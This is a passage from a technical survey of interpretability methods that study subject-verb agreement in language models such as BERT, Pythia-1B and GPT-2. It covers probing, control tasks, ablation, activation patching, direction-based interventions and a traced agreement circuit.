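| Natural sentences, familiar subject-verb pair | 3.3% | 22.9% |
| Natural sentences, new pair | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| Nonsense sentences, familiar pair | 15.6% | 41.2% |
| Nonsense sentences, new pair | 17.6% | 50.0% |

BERT did only slightly worse on nouns and verbs that had each occurred in training but never together. So it can't be relying only on a memorized list of pairs, but it could still have a separate agreement step for each verb.

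BERT's error rate varied by verb. It erred on 2.2% of the nonsense sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the incorrect form, and on 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one. To check that frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues removed every training sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put back controlled numbers of those sentences. Errors still increased when they made the incorrect form more common and kept the frequency of the correct form constant.

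This could mean that BERT has no general rule, but a general rule could also produce the same errors. "Combat" is about 102 times as common in the training text as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. Suppose that frequency alone favours "combat" by log 102, or about 4.6, and that a singular subject adds 3.0 in favour of "combats". "Combat" is still favoured by 1.6, so accuracy would count this as a failure. Comparing G^b with G^s would show that changing the subject from singular to plural still shifts the balance between the two forms in the right direction.

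Newer models make far fewer errors. On sentences with one attractor, Pythia-1B errs less than a fifth as often as the billion-parameter network from 2016, although it was tested on simple template sentences rather than sentences from Wikipedia. Across ten training runs, the smaller Pythia-410M reached a median final accuracy of 91.7% on the same strict measure.

Broader benchmarks test agreement along with many other grammatical patterns. BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena, and MultiBLiMP has pairs in many languages. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, treat it as established that language models reliably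 distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and use the pairs to look for units that respond differently to each kind.

### Training a probe for number

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. To build one for grammatical number, the researcher runs the network on many sentences, records the activations at one layer and one word, and labels each record "singular" or "plural". A linear probe learns a weight *w* for each activation *a*, plus a constant *c*:

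p(singular) = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w_n* *a_n* + *c*)

The function σ turns any real value into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights define a number direction. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences, where guessing would be right about half the time if singular and plural are equally common. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of these activations can extract information about grammatical number. Low accuracy does not rule out this information, because extracting it might require a more complicated classifier.

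Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied this method to the English LSTM from the nonsense-sentence study. They used 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and trained ten probes, one for each of five kinds of activation in each of the network's two layers. Averaged over all the words, the probe for the second layer's memory was right 91% of the time on sentences where the LSTM later chose the correct verb, but only 65% of the time on sentences where it chose the wrong one. This difference was already present at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, so the errors came partly from the network storing the subject's number badly from the start.

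They also trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the subject worked poorly on later words, but probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked at each other's positions. The network apparently changes how it encodes number soon after the subject, so a direction found at one word may be useless at the next.

Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to adjust the network's activations. Right after the subject, they changed the activations slightly to move the probes' output towards the correct answer, then let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences. The small change affected the verb prediction several words later, which is better evidence that the network uses the information the probes detect than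 any probe accuracy. The method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it isn't a practical way to improve a network.

Probes also help find where an error comes from. Wei and colleagues trained one to read the number the sentence required, and another to read whether a given verb form was singular or plural. For rare verbs, the second probe often failed, and the two probes' combined errors came close to BERT's own error rate. BERT seemed to apply the rule correctly to verbs whose number it had encoded wrongly. When a more common competing form caused the error, the second probe could still read the verb's number, but BERT predicted the common form anyway. Wei and colleagues left open whether frequency had overridden the rule in those cases or BERT had no rule to override.

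### Control tasks

A probe is a learning system, so a flexible one might learn the answers on its own. If the activations at a noun reveal only which noun it is, the probe could memorise from its training data that, for example, "keys" is plural and "key" is singular, even if the network had never grouped the plural nouns together.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a control task, every word receives a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. For number, the control might label "key" and "keys" both as plural and "cabinet" as singular. There is no pattern to find, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

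selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, because it did almost as well on the random ones. With a hidden layer of 10 units, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real labels, but its score on the random ones fell to 80.6%.

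Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations really encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution. Its probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test had indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that using random labels does not guarantee that the activations lack the relevant information. Activations that identify a word also contain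 the information needed to look up its random label. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

A more direct safeguard for grammatical number is to test the probe on nouns that were absent from its training data. Memorising cannot supply a random label for a new noun, but a probe that has found a real number direction should still work. Wei and colleagues tested their probe for the required number on new subjects.

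The choice of training sentences also matters. In "The keys to the rooms", the subject and the most recent noun are both plural. If the two nouns match in number in every training sentence, we can't tell whether a probe reads the number of the subject or of the most recent noun. Only sentences with attractors, where the two nouns differ in number, can separate these cases.

### Two number codes in one network

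That distinction exists in the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured the effect on agreement. Two units stood out, and each mattered for only one number. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, like "the boys near the car greet", fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Removing either unit did little harm when at most two words, none of them a noun, separated the subject from the verb. With three such words, as in "the boys openly and deliberately greet", removing the unit for the subject's number lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points.

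The network therefore must have had another source of number information for the easy sentences. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the subject, excluding the two special units, and then applied it to later words. The probe predicted the subject's number correctly for several words but was almost always wrong at the attractor, because the rest of the network tracked the number of the most recent noun. Ten units in the second layer each showed this pattern, and removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did.

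A probe trained at the subject could therefore have found either of two codes, but only one of them persists after an attractor. The researchers also noticed that the two long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, perhaps because the units that track the most recent noun outweighed them.

The long-range units also need a signal that controls when they keep a stored number and when they replace it. Lakretz and colleagues searched for units whose activations reflected how deeply nested each word was in the sentence's structure. One of these, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to the verb, and its activity then dropped sharply. It had unusually strong connections to the parts of both number units that control whether they keep or replace their contents. Its high activity makes them keep the subject's number through the words in between,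 which is much of what the model must do to ignore an attractor.

### Readable but unused

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that a linear probe could recover a noun's number almost perfectly from BERT's activations at every layer. To find out at which layers BERT needed this information, they removed it. They trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. For nouns, this took between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer.

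They removed it either at the subject noun or at the masked position where BERT must fill in the verb. The table shows how much agreement accuracy fell as a result, in percentage points. Layer 0 is the embedding.

| Layer | Removed at the noun | Removed at the verb position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

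Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, apart from small losses at layer 0. From layer 9 on, a probe could still read the noun's number perfectly at the noun, but deleting it there made no difference because the information had already reached the verb position. Locating the rule by probe accuracy would therefore have included four layers of the noun's activations that no longer affected agreement in BERT.

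Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Deleting the noun directions at the verb position, or the verb directions at the noun position, did little harm. Yet a single linear probe trained on both nouns and verbs could read number from both without error. Removing number with mixed probes of this kind had little effect at the verb position, so the direction that the probe found was not a common code that BERT used.

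Preventing the verb position from attending directly to the subject lowered performance by only about 10 points, compared with up to 40 when no word could attend to the subject. Most of the information therefore passed through other words in the sentence, where someone who probed only the subject and the verb would miss it.

Information that a probe can read from a network may have nothing to do with the network's task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied very small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, that learned to continue sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, a network needs to identify the most recent unclosed bracket, but it does not need the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. A probe could nevertheless read the depth fairly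 well, with a correlation of 0.67 between its estimates and the true values. Deleting the direction for depth did not reduce accuracy in the networks trained on harder versions of the task. But blocking attention from each position to the most recent unclosed bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random link.

These networks may need depth after all. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions their probes had found from the second layer's queries and keys, instead of from the residual stream, attention to the correct bracket collapsed. The directions apparently help the head find its target.

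Another general problem is that deleting a single direction can leave the same information elsewhere in the network. Jiang (2026) illustrates this in *Refit the Probe* with a two-number example. Suppose a network stores the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly, and so can the network. If the network's answers don't change, this may be only because it was using the second copy. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after the deletion and checking that it fails. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence tasks, new probes almost always recovered the original accuracy after one deletion. Removing directions until no probe worked, as Lasri and colleagues had done, reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while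 removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a pilot on subject-verb agreement. They trained four networks of the same small design on template sentences with one subject and up to three prepositional phrases, whose nouns could be singular or plural. Each network chose the correct verb at least 99% of the time. Blocking a single link in the second layer, from the verb position back to the subject, reduced three of the four to chance. The fourth moved some of the information through its first layer and failed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers. Such a small network has few routes for the information, which may be why one link matters much more here than in BERT.

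No network could do this task without the subject's number, so they are wrong to present the pilot as another case of information that is readable but not needed. The pilot's results are about the route the number takes. A probe read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy in all four networks, which gave no sign that one of them used a different route from the others. Researchers can find candidate locations by reading activations, but to learn which of them a network uses, they have to change the activations and see whether the verb changes too.

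## Testing candidates by changing activations

To find out whether a network uses a candidate part, researchers change that part's activations while the network processes a sentence and check whether the verb changes. They call this an intervention. Suppose the candidate is an attention head that seems to bring the subject's number to the last word of "The key to the cabinets". The test has four steps:

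1. Run the network normally and record log p(is) − log p(are).
2. Run it again on the same sentence, but replace the head's output with other numbers.
3. Let the later layers continue from the altered residual stream.
4. Record log p(is) − log p(are) again, and repeat the comparison on many sentences.

Both runs use the same words and weights, and the network computes the same things up to the replacement, so any difference in the verb preference must come from the replacement. The meaning of that difference depends on which numbers the researcher put in.

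### Removing a part's contribution

Zero ablation replaces a part's activations with zeros, which are often unusual values for that part. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 after singular subjects and 3 after plural ones. Setting it to 0 removes the difference between singular and plural, but also puts the activation far below any level that the later layers normally receive. If the model then gets verbs wrong, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the lost information about number.

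Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many sentences, which is 4 if half of the subjects are singular. This keeps the neuron's typical contribution and removes only the variation between sentences. The average depends on which sentences are used. If three quarters of them had singular subjects, it would be 4.5, and the neuron would still push the model towards the singular.

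Mean ablation can also miss a part that does the same thing in all the averaged sentences, because the part's activation stays the same. The part then looks unnecessary even if the network needs it. In other cases, ablation does damage that is too general. Yao and colleagues, for example, excluded the first layer's MLP at the subject from their search in Pythia-1B because ablating it was "globally destructive".

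### Patching between minimal pairs

In patching, the replacement activations come from another sentence. The researcher runs the network on the source sentence, "The keys to the cabinets", and stores the head's output. The researcher then runs the network on the base sentence, "The key to the cabinets", replacing the head's output with the stored one. If the head carries the subject's number, the network should now favour "are", even though the subject of the base sentence is "key".

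Patching is a more demanding test than ablation because the patched model should give a particular wrong answer. General damage would tend to weaken the preference for "is", but there is no obvious reason it would produce a strong preference for "are". Patching is also close to what Davies meant by revision, since it changes the information a part carries and leaves the part in place.

Yao and colleagues turn the two kinds of intervention into two scores. Both use the agreement gap, which is G^b on base sentences and G^s on source sentences. For a part *C*,

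necessity = (G^b − G^{C←avg}) / G^b

sufficiency = (G^b − G^{C←s}) / (G^b − G^s)

Here G^{C←avg} is the gap on base sentences after mean ablation of *C*, and G^{C←s} is the gap on base sentences after patching *C* from the source. A necessity of 100% means ablating the part reduces the gap between the two verb forms to zero. A sufficiency of 100% means patching the part has the same effect as changing the subject from "key" to "keys". Either score can be negative or exceed 100%, for example if the part had been pushing the output toward the wrong verb.

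Some researchers define "sufficient" differently, calling a part sufficient if the model still gets agreement right when they ablate everything else. Yao and colleagues avoided this definition because it is hard to say what "everything else" should include when the part is a single head.

### One without the other

If every part simply added its own amount to the gap, the two scores would be equal. Ablation would move a part's contribution from its singular value to halfway between singular and plural. Patching would move it twice as far, but the sufficiency formula also divides by a number twice as large, because G^s is the negative of G^b when each pair is used in both directions. The scores differ only because later steps do not simply add their inputs.

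Take a made-up network with two heads that both carry number. After a singular subject, head A sends 3 and head B sends 1. After a plural subject they send −3 and −1, so the average for each is 0. A later step adds the two signals, cuts off the total at 1 or −1, and multiplies by 3 to give the gap. On a singular sentence, the interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | Sum of signals | Gap |
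|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| Ablate A | 1 | 3 |
| Patch A from the plural sentence | −2 | −3 |
| Ablate B | 3 | 3 |
| Patch B from the plural sentence | 2 | 3 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |

Head A has a sufficiency of 100% and a necessity of 0%. It can reverse the verb on its own, but ablating it doesn't change the verb because head B is enough to reach the cut-off. Head B scores zero on both measures, although it can determine the verb when A is ablated. Only ablating both heads shows that the network depends on them.

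A part can also be necessary without being sufficient. Unit 1150 in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied makes other units keep storing the subject's number. Its activation depends on how deeply nested a word is, and the nesting is the same in "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets". Patching the unit's activation from one sentence into the other would therefore change it very little, even if removing the unit made the network lose the subject's number.

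### Total effects, indirect effects and single paths

Patching single neurons is an application of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding out how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied it to agreement. They start from a ratio *y*, the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and define two effects:

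total effect = *y* after changing the subject's number / original *y* − 1

indirect effect = *y* after patching one neuron / original *y* − 1

The total effect comes from changing the sentence's subject, with "right" and "wrong" still defined by the original subject. The indirect effect comes from keeping the original sentence but setting the neuron to the value it would have had with the other subject.

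Suppose a network gives "is" a probability of 0.20 after "The key to the cabinets" and "are" a probability of 0.01, so *y* is 0.05. After "The keys to the cabinets" the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.30, and *y* is 30. The total effect is 30/0.05 − 1 = 599. If patching one neuron raises *y* from 0.05 to 0.06, its indirect effect is 0.2. These numbers are hard to compare directly, but logarithms connect them to the earlier formula. For a single pair,

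sufficiency = log(1 + indirect effect) / log(1 + total effect)

which comes to about 3% for this neuron.

Finlayson and colleagues found average total effects between 1,000 and 5,000 in versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 when the verb came right after the subject. Versions with random weights had total effects near zero, so the preference came from training rather than the network's design. Because total effects are ratios, a few sentences on which the model is extremely confident can dominate the average.

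An indirect effect measures how much passes through a neuron but not where it goes next. A neuron at "key" might influence the verb through several attention heads. Path patching tests one route at a time by changing only what one part passes to another. Yao and colleagues used a method of this type. They first patch a neuron and measure the change in the gap. They then patch it again while holding one head's input from that position at its original value. If the first patch lowers the gap by 1.0 and the second by only 0.3, they attribute the 0.7 difference to the route through that head. This subtraction can mislead when two heads can each deliver the whole signal, because blocking only one does not reduce the patch's effect, so neither head appears to matter.

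### Gradients as a shortcut

Testing every neuron in this way would take too long. Each of Pythia-1B's 131,072 MLP neurons has a separate activation at each of the five words in "The key to the cabinets". Patching these activations one at a time across 400 minimal pairs would take about 262 million runs.

Gradient-based attribution estimates the results instead. A gradient is a slope, in this case the rate at which the agreement gap changes as one activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes such slopes during training, gives the slopes for all activations in a single backward pass through the network. Attribution patching then estimates the effect of each patch as

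(activation on source − activation on base) × slope

This estimate would be exact if the gap changed linearly, but it is badly wrong in the example with two heads. The signals there sum to 4, well past the cut-off, so a slight change to head A does not affect the gap. The slope is therefore zero, and so is the estimated effect of patching A, even though patching it reverses the verb.

Yao and colleagues used a variant called Relevance Patching, which multiplies each neuron's activation on the base sentence by a modified slope. The method computes this slope after freezing every non-linear function at its value from the ordinary run, which makes the network linear for that sentence. In the example, the later step turned a sum of 4 into a gap of 3, so one could treat it as multiplying by 0.75. Head A would then score 2.25 and head B 0.75. Both appear as candidates, but the scores do not reveal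 that the network can spare either one. Yao and colleagues therefore treated high scores as hypotheses and tested the neurons by ablation and patching.

### Patching along a direction

Replacing a whole list of activations changes everything that distinguishes the two sentences at that point. To test a number direction, the researcher changes only the amount of activation along it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark for methods of this type, use the formula

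new activations = *b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*) *a*

where *b* and *s* are the lists of activations on the base and source sentences and *a* is a direction of length 1. The product *b*·*a* measures how far *b* extends along the direction. The formula replaces that amount with the source's amount and leaves the rest of *b* alone. In the earlier network with three activations per word, "key" had the pattern (−2, 5, −1), and in one sentence "keys" had the pattern (2, −3, 4). Patching the first along the direction (1, 0, 0) gives (2, 5, −1), which has the plural's first value and otherwise still matches "key".

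The direction can come from the weights of a probe trained to separate singular from plural, or from subtracting the average activations for singular subjects from those for plural ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the direction from its effect on the predicted verb. It starts with a random direction, patches along it, and measures how probable the source sentence's verb has become. It then uses gradients to adjust the direction, but not the network's weights, so that this verb becomes more probable, and repeats the process on further pairs of sentences.

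Hao and Linzen, whose experiments on BERT reversed most of its verbs, found up to eight directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction, as Lasri and colleagues had done. They then changed the activations *h* as follows:

new activations = *h* − α(λ₁*b*₁ + … + λ_k *b_k*)

Each λ is the amount of activation along one direction *b*. Setting α to 1 erases grammatical number from those directions, and setting it to 2 reverses the sign of each λ. Erasure alone should make BERT guess, with an error rate of about 50%, so an error rate of 85% indicates that the network had received the opposite number. But that result required α = 5, which turns each λ into −4λ. Smaller values gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

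The intervention seemed to fail in layers 10 to 12 because Hao and Linzen had trained the probes at the subject, and the number information had moved by then. When they used probes trained at the verb position, accuracy in the last layer fell to 7.6%. They got similar results when they repeated the main experiment on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points. To check for side effects, they changed the same directions at words that are neither nouns nor verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before, so the number directions evidently carry little other information. By contrast, changing eight random directions increased BERT's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 53.

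*CausalGym* compares several ways of finding a direction. It scores a patch by how far the patch shifts the log odds from the base's verb to the source's, which is the top line of the sufficiency formula. Three of its 29 tasks test subject-verb agreement. The table gives Pythia-1B's results for sentences like "The guard behind the managers is". Each result is the score at the best word position in each layer, averaged over layers.

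| Source of the direction | Shift in log odds | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 5.81 | 4.74 |
| Linear probe | 4.78 | 6.26 |
| Difference of averages | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| Main direction of variation | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| None (all activations patched) | 4.91 | 6.27 |

Changing the activations along a single probe direction affects the verb nearly as much as replacing all 2,048 of them, so most of what matters for the verb at these positions lies along that direction. Changing them along the main direction of variation has very little effect, because words differ in many ways that have nothing to do with grammatical number.

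The selectivity column is based on the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang devised for probes. Arora and colleagues replaced the two verb forms with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", measured how far each method could shift the balance between them, and subtracted this from the shift for the real verbs. DAS had the largest effect on the real verbs, but the probe was more selective. DAS can partly create a link between subject and output that the network never learned, and it finds directions with an effect even in untrained networks. The control is imperfect for agreement because "give" is a plural verb form, which may be why several selectivity scores are higher than the shifts for the real verbs.

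### One axis in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a number direction in six open models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The study used 1,200 sentences that combined a subject with an attractor of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". Some were deliberately ungrammatical ("There key near the boxes"). Schiffman used half the sentences to find the direction and the other half to test it.

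The method, called Algorithmic Core Extraction, looks for directions that satisfy two conditions: activations vary along them from sentence to sentence, and the verb preference is sensitive to that variation. It works as follows:

1. For each sentence *i*, record the activations at the last word and subtract the average over all sentences. Call the result *h_i*.
2. For each sentence *j*, compute the gradient *g_j* of the verb score, which is the scores of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was".
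3. Multiply every *h_i* with every *g_j*. Each product estimates how much the distinctive activations of one sentence would shift the verb in another.
4. Break this grid of products into simpler patterns, ordered by size, with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The largest pattern assigns each sentence a weight *u_i*.
5. Add up the activations with those weights: *u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂ + … . The total gives the direction.

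A single pattern dominated in every model. In five of them, its squared size was 40 to 531 times that of the next largest. The ratio was far larger in GPT-2 Large, but only because Schiffman took that model's direction from the final state, where the verb score is a weighted sum of the activations, so there can be only one direction.

Schiffman then kept only the activation along this axis, removed it, or flipped it to the opposite side of the average. Each result is the probability that a random plural sentence gets a higher plural-verb score than a random singular one, so 1 is perfect agreement, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is complete reversal.

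| Model | Unchanged | Axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

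In the table, agreement improved when Schiffman discarded everything except the axis, and removing the axis took the scores well below chance. The attractors probably explain both results. If the activations outside the axis carry the number of the most recent noun, they interfere with the correct verb in ordinary runs and determine the verb once the axis is gone. The axis would then be the main route for the subject's number, but these models would still have a second number signal that affects the verb, much as the LSTM did.

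The axis is also close to the output. It ranges from layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1 to the last layer in Gemma-2 and GPT-2 Large, and the intervention applies only to the last word. By then the network has already completed most of the processing that identifies the subject, so the axis shows where the result ends up, not how the network computed it.

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, which keeping or flipping it does not. Schiffman also tested the direction that the network's last transformation uses to tell plural verbs from singular ones. Keeping only that direction preserved agreement, but removing it did not destroy agreement. A different task gave a similar result. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". Flipping a small set of directions at the last word reversed the choice of name in all six models, but removing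 them left scores of at least 0.80.

Schiffman compared models whose activations have different dimensions by giving them the same sentences and correlating the sentences' positions along each model's axis. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Any two axes that separate singular from plural will correlate somewhat, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman controlled for the grammatical number of the subject and the attractor. The axes therefore also rank sentences somewhat similarly by how strongly singular or plural they are.

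Schiffman also flipped the axis while the models wrote free text. Wherever "is", "are", "was" or "were" was reasonably probable as the next word, the procedure estimated how strongly the verb preference responded to the axis and applied just enough change to reverse the preference. GPT-2 Medium continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed". LLaMA-3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides" and later "we has". "Have" and "has" were not used to find the axis, which suggests that it represents number in general and not just a preference among four words. The later errors are weaker evidence, because a model that has already made grammatical errors may keep making them.

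### Patches that work by an unused route

Even a patch that reverses the verb reliably might not act on the information that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that it can activate a "dormant parallel pathway" instead. A made-up network with three activations shows how:

- The first is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and the network uses it to choose the verb.
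- The second has the same values, but no later step uses it.
- The third is always 0, although a later step would respond if it were not.

The verb score is the first activation plus twice the third, and a positive score favours "is". Now patch the singular sentence from the plural one along a direction made up equally of the second and third activations:

| Case | Activations | Verb score |
|---|---|---|
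| Singular subject | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Plural subject | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Singular subject, patched | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The patch completely switches the verb from singular to plural, even though the activation that normally decides the verb's number keeps its singular value. The patch transfers part of the singular-plural difference in the unused second activation to the third, which is never active in ordinary runs.

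Ablation does not expose the problem. Removing the direction gives (1, 0.5, −0.5) and a score of 0, while keeping only the direction gives (0, 0.5, 0.5) and a score of 1, so a misleading direction can pass all three of Schiffman's tests. Schiffman cites the warning and relies on ablations to address it, but the way the axis is constructed offers better protection. The axis is a weighted sum of activations from real sentences, so an activation that is 0 in every sentence is also 0 in the axis. The same is true of a difference of averages, and the two directions were close (their cosine similarity was 0.92, where 1 means identical). DAS has no such restriction, since it can select any direction that affects the output.

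In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations. The example suggests how this could happen. The real singular and plural activations differ along (1, 1, 0). The network never uses half of this direction, but patching along it changes the first activation in the normal way, so it would be a mistake to call the direction an illusion because of its unused half. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that occurred in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching along directions but ask for additional evidence that a direction is faithful to the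 network.

One useful check is to compare the effect of patching the direction with that of patching all the activations. A larger effect from the direction suggests an illusion. If the later step multiplied the third activation by 4 instead of 2, the misleading patch would give a score of −3, compared with −1 for a real plural. In *CausalGym*, DAS directions for agreement shifted Pythia-1B's verbs about a fifth further than patching everything did. On a task about how a comma changes the continuation of a sentence, the DAS shift was 22.09, compared with 3.20 for patching everything. The agreement results are much less suspicious than the comma results, though an excess doesn't prove an illusion, because a full patch may also bring in information that opposes the change.

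Researchers can also check whether the patched activations stay within the range that real sentences produce. The third activation in the example would fail this check, and Hao and Linzen's strongest setting might too, since it moves the activations to the other side, four times as far out as they started. Researchers can also use new sentences and untrained networks to test whether the search has merely found a way to force the output.

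The most direct check is to find which parts of the model produce the signal along a direction, and which parts respond to it, in ordinary runs. In Gemma 2B, these parts include the attention head and neuron 2069.

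## A complete example: the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues used these methods to trace a route from the subject to the verb in the fully trained Pythia-1B. Their circuit consists of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Measurements and the researchers' decisions each determined much of it.

### Finding the parts

The search used 400 minimal pairs made from a template, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The pairs used 16 subject nouns, all words for people, and six prepositions. The model had to prefer "is", "was" or "has" after a singular subject and "are", "were" or "have" after a plural one. The test set had another 192 pairs, with the same nouns in new combinations.

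To find the head, Yao and colleagues ablated and patched each of the 128 heads at the last word before the verb. They scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. Head 7 of layer 13 scored 67.1%. The next highest, head 2 of layer 15, scored 14.2%, and no other head reached 7%.

The researchers ranked the neurons with Relevance Patching, which takes about 40 seconds of computing per word position. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *RelP* and compared its estimates with the results of real patching, using the task of completing sentences like "John gave a drink to" with the right name. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

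That comparison scored whole MLP outputs, so it doesn't guarantee a good ranking of single neurons. As a check, Yao and colleagues also ranked the neurons with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several steps between the source activation and the base activation. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 in both rankings.

The researchers found a few of the candidates by another method. Before ranking the neurons, they had used distributed alignment search to find a number direction in each layer. This direction changed from layer to layer, apparently because the MLPs kept adding information about number, so the researchers looked for neurons whose contribution pointed along the next layer's number direction when the subject changed from singular to plural. They picked some of these by hand and added them to the highly ranked neurons, for a total of 21 candidates.

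Yao and colleagues pruned the circuit last. They left out each candidate neuron in turn, measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency again, and dropped the neuron whose removal made the least difference. They repeated this with the remaining 20 neurons, and again with 19. Retesting each time guards against dropping two neurons that do the same job.

### Ten plural detectors and eight verb neurons

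Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 (Pythia-1B's layers are numbered from 0 to 15). To find what activates them, Yao and colleagues gave the model 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 words that are not nouns, each after "The". Each neuron's average activation was between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns but close to −0.1 on singular nouns, about the same as on words that are not nouns. These neurons are plural detectors, and the circuit has no matching detectors for singular subjects, so at this stage only the absence of the plural signal indicates a singular subject.

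Head 7 of layer 13 then carries the signal to the last word before the verb. As Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) note in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the heads and the MLP of a Pythia layer work in parallel, so the MLP in layer 13 cannot respond to this head. The first neurons that can are in layer 14. The circuit includes eight neurons from layers 14 and 15, with these average activations:

| Neuron | Singular subject | Plural subject | Effect on the correct verb |
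|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, neuron 1160 | −0.06 | 2.88 | Supports |
| Layer 14, neuron 4146 | 1.67 | −0.05 | Supports |
| Layer 14, neuron 6888 | 0.95 | −0.11 | Supports |
| Layer 14, neuron 6221 | −0.05 | 0.69 | Opposes |
| Layer 15, neuron 2511 | −0.05 | 1.36 | Opposes |
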